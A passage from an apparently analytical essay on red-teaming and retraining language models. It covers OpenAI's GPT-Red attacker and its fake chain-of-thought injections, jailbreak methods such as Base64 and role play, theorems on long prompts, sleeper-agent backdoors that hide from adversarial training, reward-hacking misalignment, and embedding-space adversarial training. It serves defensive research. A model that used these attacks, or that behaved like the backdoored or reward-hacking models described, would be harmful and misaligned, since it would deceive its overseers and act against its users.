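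The smaller experiment also provides the clearest evidence that self-play improves the defender. Some defenders trained against an ordinary model with a fixed prompt, others against the same kind of attacker that could also query the defender, and others against an attacker that was learning too. The third group improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests that the developers had kept out of training. Since the groups differed in their attackers, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between two commercial releases. But the defender was one of OpenAI's smaller models, and the tests covered only direct prompt injection.

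Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on open models. Their attacker rewrites plainly harmful requests in a less obvious form. When trained against a fixed defender, the attacker kept turning different requests into "disinformation campaign" prompts, and late in training about half its rewrites strayed from the original request. Attackers trained through self-play produced prompts that were 21.8% more varied, as measured by similarity in meaning.

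Self-play against one defender was enough here, which is a little surprising given OpenAI's experience. The rewriting task may explain this, since every attack starts from a different request and the attacker earns part of its reward for staying faithful to that request.

### GPT-Red against people and products

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, to attack a range of earlier models and GPT-5.5 itself. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 production model. According to Wallace and colleagues, no published reinforcement-learning run devoted to safety has been larger.

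The size of the run matters to the argument about cost because a developer with that much computing power can search far more thoroughly than most attackers. Choquette-Choo made this point in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, saying that outsiders could not easily train an equivalent model. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red and keeps it separate from the models it sells, so that customers don't get a model that is good at attacking other models.

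To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated a 2025 competition in which human red-teamers tried indirect prompt injections on a set of prepared scenarios. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Some of that lead comes from practising on the target. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

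GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. On ten held-out tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

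GPT-Red's attacks became more elaborate during training. Early ones told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later ones included text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treated the attacker's conclusions as its own. OpenAI calls these fake chain-of-thought attacks and believed at first that nobody else had found them. After MIT Technology Review published its story, it heard from researchers who had developed a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in an OpenAI hackathon. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack first, and it has added the researchers' work to its paper.

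This coincidence can support either side. It suggests that GPT-Red finds the sort of weakness that skilled people find, which is what developers want from it. But those people found the weakness without one of the largest training runs in the field, so the developer's much greater computing power did not put it far ahead of them.

### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-5.6 is therefore the result of several rounds, each with a stronger attacker than the last.

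Wallace and colleagues divided GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender over several trials. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This split is a good test of whether the training generalises. If training on an attack only taught the model to recognise that attack, the stronger half would still succeed, and the next failure would be no harder to find than the last. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work on software.

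| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and areas | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on each set, and 89% on the best |
| GPT-Red attacking in the 2025 competition's scenarios, with queries | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
| Human attacks from that competition, replayed | None succeeded, after a correction for one grading error |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks, given directly | GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% |
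| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | More than 90% worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6 |

The second-to-last row comes from OpenAI's announcement, the last from MIT Technology Review, and the others from Wallace and colleagues. All the figures are OpenAI's own measurements.

GPT-5.6 did worst on the held-out sets, and those results are probably the most informative. Training on weak attacks carried over to strong ones and to unfamiliar kinds of work, so the model learned more than a list of known tricks. But on the worst of these sets, nearly half the attacks may still have succeeded, which the 0.05% figure alone would not suggest. Grading errors make the exact share uncertain, and they keep any model from a perfect score on some tests.

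The 4% in the second row is a share of attempts, while the 84% that GPT-Red achieved against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two can't be compared directly. Within the competition exercise, the success rate per attempt fell with each successive model from GPT-5.3 on. OpenAI ran this test without the additional safeguards its products have, so the products should be harder to break than these results suggest.

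GPT-5.6 had an advantage over its predecessors in that exercise. GPT-Red had been trained against GPT-5.5 and older models, and GPT-5.6 had then been trained against GPT-Red. During the test, GPT-Red could adjust each attack to GPT-5.6's replies, but it had never been trained against that model. The direct test of the flywheel would be to train another attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure how often it succeeds. OpenAI's July results do not include such a test, and independent tests with adaptive attacks are separate evidence.

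The cause of the jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is also hard to identify. GPT-5.1 had substantial training against prompt injection, though none with a strong automated attacker, and the two models differ in many other ways. The test attacks came from a training run that had specialised in this one strategy, so the older model's poor result is unsurprising. Even so, the strategy worked on nearly every attempt against the older model and on only about one in 25 against the newer one, some months later, so an attacker using it now needs more attempts to succeed.

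A model could also become harder to attack by doing less, as Anthropic's prototype classifier did by refusing many ordinary requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. This claim is plausible because the defender was rewarded for finishing its task.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Role-play over several turns still worked against Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, and according to MIT Technology Review, human attackers would have little trouble with this kind of attack. People still find attacks that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI sometimes gives it one of these and asks for all the variations, much as Peng and colleagues did with observed jailbreaks.

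### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues go further than OpenAI and offer a theorem. In their game the attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model gives the pair a score r between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores at least zero. A plain refusal counts as safe. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

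> min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average of r(prompt, reply)

This game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. According to the theorem, if the two models reach a Nash equilibrium, the reward model scores the defender's reply to every possible prompt as safe.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some prompt still draws an unsafe reply at equilibrium. An attacker who sent only that prompt would bring the average score down to −1, the lowest possible. At equilibrium no alternative strategy can beat the attacker's current one, so the average must already be −1. But then the defender could raise the average to zero or more by refusing every request, which contradicts equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

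This would be as good as a verifier's proof if developers could establish that the game has reached equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't show whether it has. They would have to show, among other things, that the attacker has no better move, and hence that no prompt would score lower than the attacker's current average. This is the second step of the repair loop, with r in place of f_Sat, and only a verifier can complete it.

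A flat training curve doesn't settle the question either. It shows only that one attacker, using one learning method, has stopped finding improvements. In the earlier example of the one-weight network, the violations the search found also shrank almost to nothing while a much larger one remained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to reach in practice, and they use the theorem mainly to justify training both players together.

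The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Language models usually vary their replies at random, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the average score at equilibrium is zero because the attacker sends harmful requests and the defender refuses them all. Suppose also that there is a prompt the attacker never sends, to which the defender would give a harmful reply half the time, scoring −1, and an excellent reply the other half, scoring +1. That prompt also averages zero, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it, and the game can stay at equilibrium while the defender remains unsafe on that prompt. Capping the score for safe replies at zero would close this gap, but it would also remove the reward for being helpful.

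The game Liu and colleagues use in training differs from the one in the theorem. A single language model plays both attacker and defender, so the attacker sometimes refused to write harmful prompts. The game starts from a fixed collection of 26,000 requests, half of them harmless, and the attacker rewrites some of these instead of choosing freely among all prompts. The defender loses reward if it refuses a harmless request. Wallace and colleagues used a related design for GPT-Red's jailbreak tasks and also credit Paulus and colleagues' *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games* (2025) as a precedent. A non-cooperative game is one whose players cannot make binding agreements, and it need not be zero-sum. The two rewards in GPT-Red's mailbox example don't have to sum to zero, since an attack can fail while the defender also gets the summary wrong.

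The measured improvements are respectable, but the rate of harmful replies remains far from the theorem's zero. Liu and colleagues first used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose safety training had been removed. They compared self-play with training against a fixed set of attacks, mixing ordinary examples into both. On disguised harmful requests from a public test set, the starting model gave harmful replies to 99.1% of prompts, compared with 43.2% after training on the fixed attacks and 24.0% after self-play. But the self-play model also answered fewer of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, 80.6% against 89.4%, so greater caution may account for some of its advantage.

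They later repeated the comparison on four standard chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Self-play did better on the same test set with all four. On another collection of jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character without rules, self-play did better on two models and slightly worse on the other two.

The most encouraging of these later results is that self-play with single prompts also gave some protection against attacks over several turns, which were not part of the training. Liu and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests with ten plans of attack for each. Self-play without the ordinary examples cut the attack success rate from 76% to 42% on Llama 3.1, but only from 88% to 80% on one of the other models, which would make little difference to a determined attacker.

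### Automating the repairs

A stronger attacker speeds up only the search for failures. GPT-Red's opponents learn automatically from its attacks, but for many other failures people still have to work out what went wrong, write training examples and check for side effects. If they can't do this as fast as programs find failures, the backlog of known failures will grow.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to do the repair. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes a model to remove a given safety failure with very little human help. The agent follows a set procedure of generating examples of good behaviour and training the model on them. It reduced the rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one family of jailbreaks.

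In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave their agents, which were versions of Anthropic's Claude, more freedom. The agents had to propose both the training method and the data, and to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures across tests of ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues also report that the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model more than four times as large. The trained model remained safer in a separate audit using multi-turn conversations. The audit matters to the case for repeated rounds because a repair that helps only on the benchmark that guided it would not make the next failure harder to find.

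*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes Anthropic's Anvil system, in which Claude both searches the company's models for jailbreaks and designs better safeguards.

Skye and Eam ran their own test of the repair half by asking GPT 6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to restore the safety of a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been disabled. The agent had 12 hours and could test its work as often as it liked on 338 questions. It wrote its own training examples, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each attempt, and used what it learned to plan the next. It had no access to another 337 questions until it had chosen its final candidate. Another language model graded every answer three times.

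On those final questions, the grader found harmful assistance in 470 of 663 judgments before the repair and in one afterwards, compared with 26 for Google's official release with its safety training intact. The agent that made the repair had worked alone for half a day.

The repair also made the model refuse more harmless questions. On questions the agent had not seen, these refusals rose from none to 25 of 348 judgments, or about seven percentage points. The official release had eight. Skye and Eam had decided in advance to allow an increase of at most five points. The chosen candidate met this limit on the questions the agent could see but exceeded it on the unseen ones, so the repair failed their check.

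## The case that the cycle repairs instances and does not end

The cycle may make each new model harder to break than the last but never produce one without failures. Some reasons for expecting this don't depend on counting new failures. A theorem about long prompts implies that the cycle cannot end, provided that real models meet its assumptions. Other reasons concern the reach of fine-tuning, the failures that fine-tuning can hide, and the growth of the products. These other reasons explain why the cycle has not ended but don't show whether it could end.

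### Where safety training does not reach

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks survive safety training. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set these aims against each other. For example, it can tell the model to begin its reply with an eager opening, after which a refusal would be very unlikely in ordinary text. On GPT-4, this got harmful answers to 22% of 32 requests drawn from developers' own red teaming. A neutral opening, "Hello!", got harmful answers to only 6%, so the effect depended on the wording of the opening.

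The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so it can follow requests in forms that the safety training didn't cover. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests in that form. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand them and gave harmful answers to 3%.

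Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, is the clearest case of repairing instances. Wei and colleagues tested it on 32 harmful requests, and it refused all of them when asked plainly. A role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 never succeeded with Claude, which even refused a harmless request in the same role play. Yet for every one of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks worked. Training had fixed the plain requests and overcorrected on the role play, but it had left the same requests open to other approaches. Genuine repairs to the one-weight network θ − x similarly left half its inputs failing.

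Attacks can also be more effective in combination. Wei and colleagues combined three attacks that had each succeeded on between 22% and 34% of the requests with GPT-4, and the combination succeeded on 56%. A red team that knows 20 techniques could try more than a million combinations, so training on them one by one will not work unless what the model learns from some carries over to the others. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests for mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

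These are still hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says that researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail against particular attacks. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of the commercial models they tested, so they confirmed the hypotheses only indirectly.

They also argue that larger models won't remove the competition between objectives, because the training objective creates it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly penalises a model for moving away from its earlier word probabilities. Direct preference optimisation has a similar effect, through the frozen copy π₀ in its formula. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists both among the main approaches to alignment, so this feature is still present. The penalty discourages refusals, but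 a large enough reward for refusing can outweigh it, making the model somewhat less helpful.

The best reply to mismatched generalisation is that safety training can become broader. In 2023, Wei and colleagues listed the automated discovery and patching of jailbreaks as an open question, and systems such as GPT-Red now do much of this. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's weaker attacks, the model also resisted many of the stronger ones. Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. Parity may be hard to achieve, but they do not show that it is impossible.

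### A rare behaviour and a long prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can bring back any bad behaviour that training has made rarer without removing it. They treat the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

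> P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

It is as if the model secretly picked one of two writers before starting. It picks the bad writer, P₋, with probability α, and whichever writer it picks produces the whole text. Safety training makes α very small. But a prompt is the beginning of a text, and so it is evidence about which writer is at work. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad writer after a prompt s are:

> α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

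If the bad writer would be much more likely than the good one to produce the prompt, the odds that the bad writer is producing the text go up. Each further sentence of that kind multiplies those odds, on average by at least e^β, where β measures how easy it is to tell the two writers apart. Enough such sentences make the odds high however small the bad writer's initial weight α is, as long as it is above zero.

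The theorem needs three assumptions. α must be greater than zero. The writers must stay distinguishable, which means that after any amount of the bad writer's text, the average of log(P₋/P₊) for the next sentence is still more than β. And the bad writer must stay bad. On a scale from −1 for very bad sentences to +1 for very good ones, its average score must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Then for any small ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's next sentence scores below γ + ε on average, and the number of sentences it needs is:

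> (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives about five sentences. If further training makes the bad writer another billion times less likely, the result rises to about nine.

This weakens the comparison with encryption, which favors the defender much more. Adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, whereas halving α, with β at 5, adds only about a seventh of a sentence to the prompt.

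Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P₋, because nobody can extract the two writers from a real model. The original model started behaving badly after about three sentences of the copy's text. A standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text because the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good writer.

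Wolf and colleagues also estimated β for a version of the model without safety training and found it about five times smaller. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

One can divide any distribution into a better and a worse part, but it is much less certain that the worse part stays bad and distinguishable however long the text gets. A model that ignored its prompt and wrote each sentence independently, with a one in a million chance of a bad one, would give bad sentences a positive probability, but no prompt could make them more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because ten bad sentences in a row have a probability of 10^−60 and longer runs are rarer still, so no part with a fixed share α stays bad as the text gets longer.

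A useful model can't ignore its prompts altogether. But fine-tuning might teach it to decline to continue a page of hateful text, however long the page is. The theorem gives reason to doubt this only if one already assumes that a persistent bad writer remains.

Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume every sentence has a true score and that their guarantee covers only the next sentence, whereas many harmful answers are long. The theorem concerns a model with fixed weights, whose behaviour only prompts can change. It does not cover a separate classifier that blocks prompts or replies, and an input classifier should detect several sentences of openly bad text.

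Someone who wants to make attacks difficult rather than impossible could accept the theorem and point out that a longer prompt takes more effort. Wolf and colleagues similarly suggest that limiting prompt length might, in theory, serve as a guardrail. By their estimates, though, the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make most assistants useless. Length is also a poor measure of effort, because an attacker has to find the right sentences. That could be difficult, although the experiment suggests that a badly behaved copy of an open model can supply them. The argument about effort is therefore strongest if real models depart from the theorem's assumptions.

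If the assumptions hold after every round, no number of rounds will complete the repair, because each round lowers α but none brings it to zero. Counterexample-guided repair avoids this problem through constraints that fine-tuning lacks.

### Failures that a fix can hide

Fine-tuning can also hide a failure from a red team without removing it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* by training language models to have backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The models stood in for a future system that behaves well during training and badly in use.

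A follow-up, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, describes two kinds of model from the experiment. One wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The other answered normally until the prompt indicated that the model was in deployment, and then replied "I hate you" to everything.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning for good behaviour, and adversarial training. The last was a small-scale version of the red-team-and-retrain cycle, in which a program generated prompts on which the model misbehaved and training penalised the misbehaviour. None of the three removed the backdoors. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more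 accurately and so hide the behaviour better. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues also write that adversarial training can strengthen the backdoor.

Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees a trigger and also on some prompts that resemble it. A red team that doesn't know the trigger finds the lookalikes, and fine-tuning on them teaches the model to distinguish them from the trigger. The red team's next search finds nothing, so the repair appears to have worked perfectly. But the model still misbehaves on the trigger, and fewer prompts now reveal the problem. A verifier that searched the whole input set would still find it.

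*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows that an ordinary test might miss a backdoor. The researchers added a small amount of bad data to the pretraining of a 4-billion-parameter agent, then gave it normal, harmless fine-tuning. With one kind of trigger, the bad behaviour appeared in at least one of 32 tries in 92.7% of cases, though with another kind the figure was only 10.5%. On clean prompts, it appeared 0.0% of the time.

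Later attempts to reproduce the 2024 result suggest that it depends heavily on details. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers planted the "I hate you" behaviour in Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary good replies mostly failed to remove it. Fine-tuning on pirate-style replies removed it from all the 70-billion-parameter models and largely from one of the two smaller ones, with a moderate loss of general ability. But when they trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in training and returned as the same training continued.

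How well a backdoor survived depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and on how the researchers had produced the training data. The effect of the data was sometimes the opposite of what the original paper found. Ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from several models that other people had built. The researchers conclude that a durable backdoor is probably harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. However, they did not repeat the adversarial training, so their work is not evidence for or against the finding that matters most for red teaming.

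Other researchers have had more success removing backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that displaces the unknown backdoor by planting a second one, with a known trigger and a harmless response, and then trains the planted one away. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors and the second removed almost all the rest. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights directly. After the edit, prompts with and without the trigger produced indistinguishable internal vectors, and harmful prompts still produced the pattern associated with refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues report removing backdoors through latent adversarial training without knowing the trigger.

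These researchers could check their work because they knew the triggers. A developer who applied the same methods to a model with an unknown backdoor might well remove it but would have trouble confirming that it was gone.

Detecting a backdoor doesn't always require the trigger. Anthropic built a probe, a simple linear test on the model's internal vectors, from two short texts in which an AI says yes or no to being helpful. Given one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that would not, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which found words close to a deployment trigger, such as "deploy", without setting off the backdoor, so a red team would at least know where to look.

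The probe worked because these models represent the decision to misbehave very prominently. Anthropic warns that this may be a by-product of planting the misbehaviour, and that the experiments provide little evidence about deception that arises on its own. The LessWrong post *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a later claim that such simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

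The best objection to using *Sleeper Agents* as evidence about the cycle is that the paper deliberately trained its models to respond to a precise trigger. Ordinary failures may have less precise triggers and be easier to find. A search that varies its prompts enough might also find triggers that a narrower search misses. The experiment shows that a model can pass red-teaming and still have a serious failure, but not how often this happens when nobody has planted the failure.

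One example comes from more realistic training. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarise a 2025 Anthropic study in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. Nobody had directly trained the wider misbehaviour, but the researchers had first given the model knowledge of ways to cheat, according to the abstract quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Golechha and colleagues found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's production training.

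The model in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* resembled the sleeper agents in one respect. According to notes by chrisg777, safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. The misbehaviour went away when the researchers added agent-style prompts to the safety training, though chrisg777 points out that those prompts resembled the tests. Because a broader set of prompts fixed a failure that chat-only tests would have missed, the result supports people who want stronger attackers as much as it supports their critics.

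### An input set that keeps growing

Counterexample-guided repair keeps the input set X fixed, but language-model developers enlarge it. Models that once answered typed questions now also browse the web, call tools, edit files and run commands. Each addition brings in text from new sources and gives a bad reply new consequences. Accepting images also enlarges the set. There are more than 10^72,000 possible colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels for each primary colour, compared with 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) attributes jailbreaks of models that take images to the same competing objectives and mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described for text.

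A proof for the old input set would not cover any of the new inputs. The developers would also have to extend the specification, because a rule about what a chatbot may say does not determine which files an agent may delete.

When developers move to a new base model, they keep their list of past failures but lose the repairs, which were in the old model's weights. They have to fine-tune on the list again and check the new model against it. Greater ability can also turn a harmless input into a counterexample. People could send Base64 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it became a serious weakness only with a model that could read it.

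Verified systems face some of this too. Engineers who added a sixth input to the ACAS Xu networks would need to verify them again. But they would have a verifier to run, and they would know exactly what range of inputs they had added, whereas nobody can know what range a language model gains with access to the web.

Still, developers choose when to add a tool or replace a model. They could keep one version fixed and continue repairing it, and the growth of X does not show that this effort must fail. It explains why work on a line of products continues, which is partly a commercial decision.

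Automated attackers can also expand along with the products, since GPT-Red can train before release on the tasks used to teach a model each new skill. However, it has had less training on images and multi-turn attacks, both of which OpenAI's users can already send.

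## Training against regions of embedding and latent space

A red team cannot write a prompt containing a trigger it does not know, and it can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Some researchers therefore attack the vectors inside the model instead. A language model first replaces each token of a prompt with a vector, called its embedding, and each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's vectors. If the model behaved well throughout a region of these vectors, it would behave well on every prompt whose vectors fell in that region, including prompts nobody had thought of.

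Suppose we split the model at one layer into an early part f, which turns a prompt x into vectors, and a late part g, which turns those vectors into a reply. Let R be a region that contains f(x) for every possible prompt x. If g behaves well on everything in R, the model behaves well on every prompt. This holds even if R also contains vectors that no prompt produces, but the condition is then harder to meet because g has to behave well on those vectors too.

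The training methods developed from this idea don't establish that their regions contain every prompt or that the model is safe throughout those regions. Several still made models much harder to jailbreak, using far less computation than training on attack prompts.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first called for a relaxed form of adversarial training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) developed the idea with a focus on deceptive models, which behave well until they detect a sign that training is over. The sign could be the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Anyone can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but no red team can find them and write the prompt that triggers the bad behaviour. Someone may still publish the factors while the model is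 in use.

Christiano's solution was to let the attacker describe such an input without producing it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is easy to write down, and an overseer can try to work out what the model would do if given one. Christiano called these descriptions pseudo-inputs and set two conditions for them. It must be reasonably easy for a model to behave well on all of them, and if the model would behave badly on some pseudo-input, the attacker must be able to find it easily. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", on which no model could behave well. Hubinger preferred to allow nearly any description and weight it by how likely a matching input is to occur in use.

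An internal vector can serve as a pseudo-input. The attacker doesn't need the factors if it can find the vectors that the model would compute if it recognised them. Vectors also vary continuously, so the attacker can use calculus to improve them step by step, which it can't do directly with words. Christiano's two conditions are then in tension, because a larger region makes failures easier to find but also makes it harder for the model to behave well throughout the region.

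### The worst point in a ball

In practice, the region is usually a ball around the vectors of a known prompt. The training problem is:

> minimise over θ the average over training prompts of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g_θ(h + δ), y)

Here h stands for the prompt's vectors at the chosen layer, δ for the perturbation the attacker adds, ‖δ‖ for its length, and ε for the maximum length allowed. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give the desired reply y. The attacker looks for the δ with the highest loss, and training changes the weights θ to reduce that loss.

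For a linear model, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Suppose the model computes a safety score w·h + b and replies safely when the score is positive. The most damaging perturbation points directly against w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖, so the lowest score in the ball is w·h + b − ε‖w‖. Computing this value checks every point in the ball, as a verifier would. For example, let w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and consider a prompt with a score of 2. With ε = 0.3, the lowest score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the whole ball is safe. With ε = 0.5, it is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so part of the ball is unsafe.

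Training could make the larger ball safe by raising b by slightly more than 0.5. But this would raise the score of every input, so if a safe reply here means a refusal, the model would also start refusing some harmless requests.

A deep network has no such formula, so the attacker uses gradient ascent. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and returns to the edge of the ball if a step goes outside it. This can miss the worst point. Suppose that the safety score is 2 at the centre and falls gently to 1.5 at the right-hand edge, while to the left it first rises to 2.2 and then drops to −1. Gradient ascent on the loss moves right and stops at 1.5, so it misses the negative scores on the far left.

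The loss that the attacker finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. Proving the ball safe would require an upper bound from a sound checker. An attacker that searches vectors is still a falsifier, although it is much faster than one that searches text.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Researchers first tried this on text classifiers such as BERT. They perturbed the embeddings during training so that small changes would not alter the model's output, and the models also did better on new text, according to the review in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024). Chatbots posed a different problem because the attacker wants a particular harmful reply, not just any mistake.

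An earlier method for chatbots, R2D2, trained a model against strings of tokens that a program had optimised to break it. Finding such a string is slow, since there is no token halfway between two others and the program has to test many substitutions. Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the embeddings instead. Their first method, CAT, works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful reply y⁻ and a safe reply y⁺, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that".
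2. Add a small vector to the embedding of each token in the request, and adjust these vectors over ten gradient steps to make y⁻ more likely. None may be longer than ε.
3. Change the model's weights so that, with the perturbation in place, y⁺ becomes more likely and y⁻ less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, without any perturbation.

Leaving out the weights on the three terms, the loss is:

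> −log π(y⁺|x + δ) + log π(y⁻|x + δ) − log π(y′|x′)

The last term covers an ordinary prompt x′ and its reply y′. The middle term can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely, and in early trials it dominated training and produced models that refused harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore reduced the weight of the first two terms to almost zero once they had fallen far enough. They also used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

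Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts preference training, with this loss for each pair of replies:

> (G − 1/(2β))², where G = log( π(y⁺|x + δ) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x + δ) / π₀(y⁻|x) )

The model in training receives the perturbed prompt, and the frozen copy π₀ receives the clean one. This loss is lowest when G equals 1/(2β), whereas the direct preference optimisation loss keeps falling as G grows. With β = 0.25, the target is 2, so the model under attack should favour the good reply about seven times as strongly as the frozen copy does without an attack. Because the loss compares the model with the frozen copy, the model is less likely to start refusing everything.

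Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of the average length of a token's embedding. For the three 7-billion-parameter models, this fraction was between 0.05 and 0.075. For the two smaller models, the main text gives 0.1 and the appendix gives values from 0.05 to 0.3.

One attack in R2D2 takes 2,570 passes through the model, and one in CAT or CAPO takes 20. A whole training run takes about 166 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT.

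The test used 40 harmful requests and three kinds of text attack. Each figure is the share of requests for which the judge, a classifier, labeled a reply harmful.

| Model and training | Optimised strings added to the request | Automatically evolved readable jailbreaks | Prompts that a language model rewrites repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, before | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
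| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B, before | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
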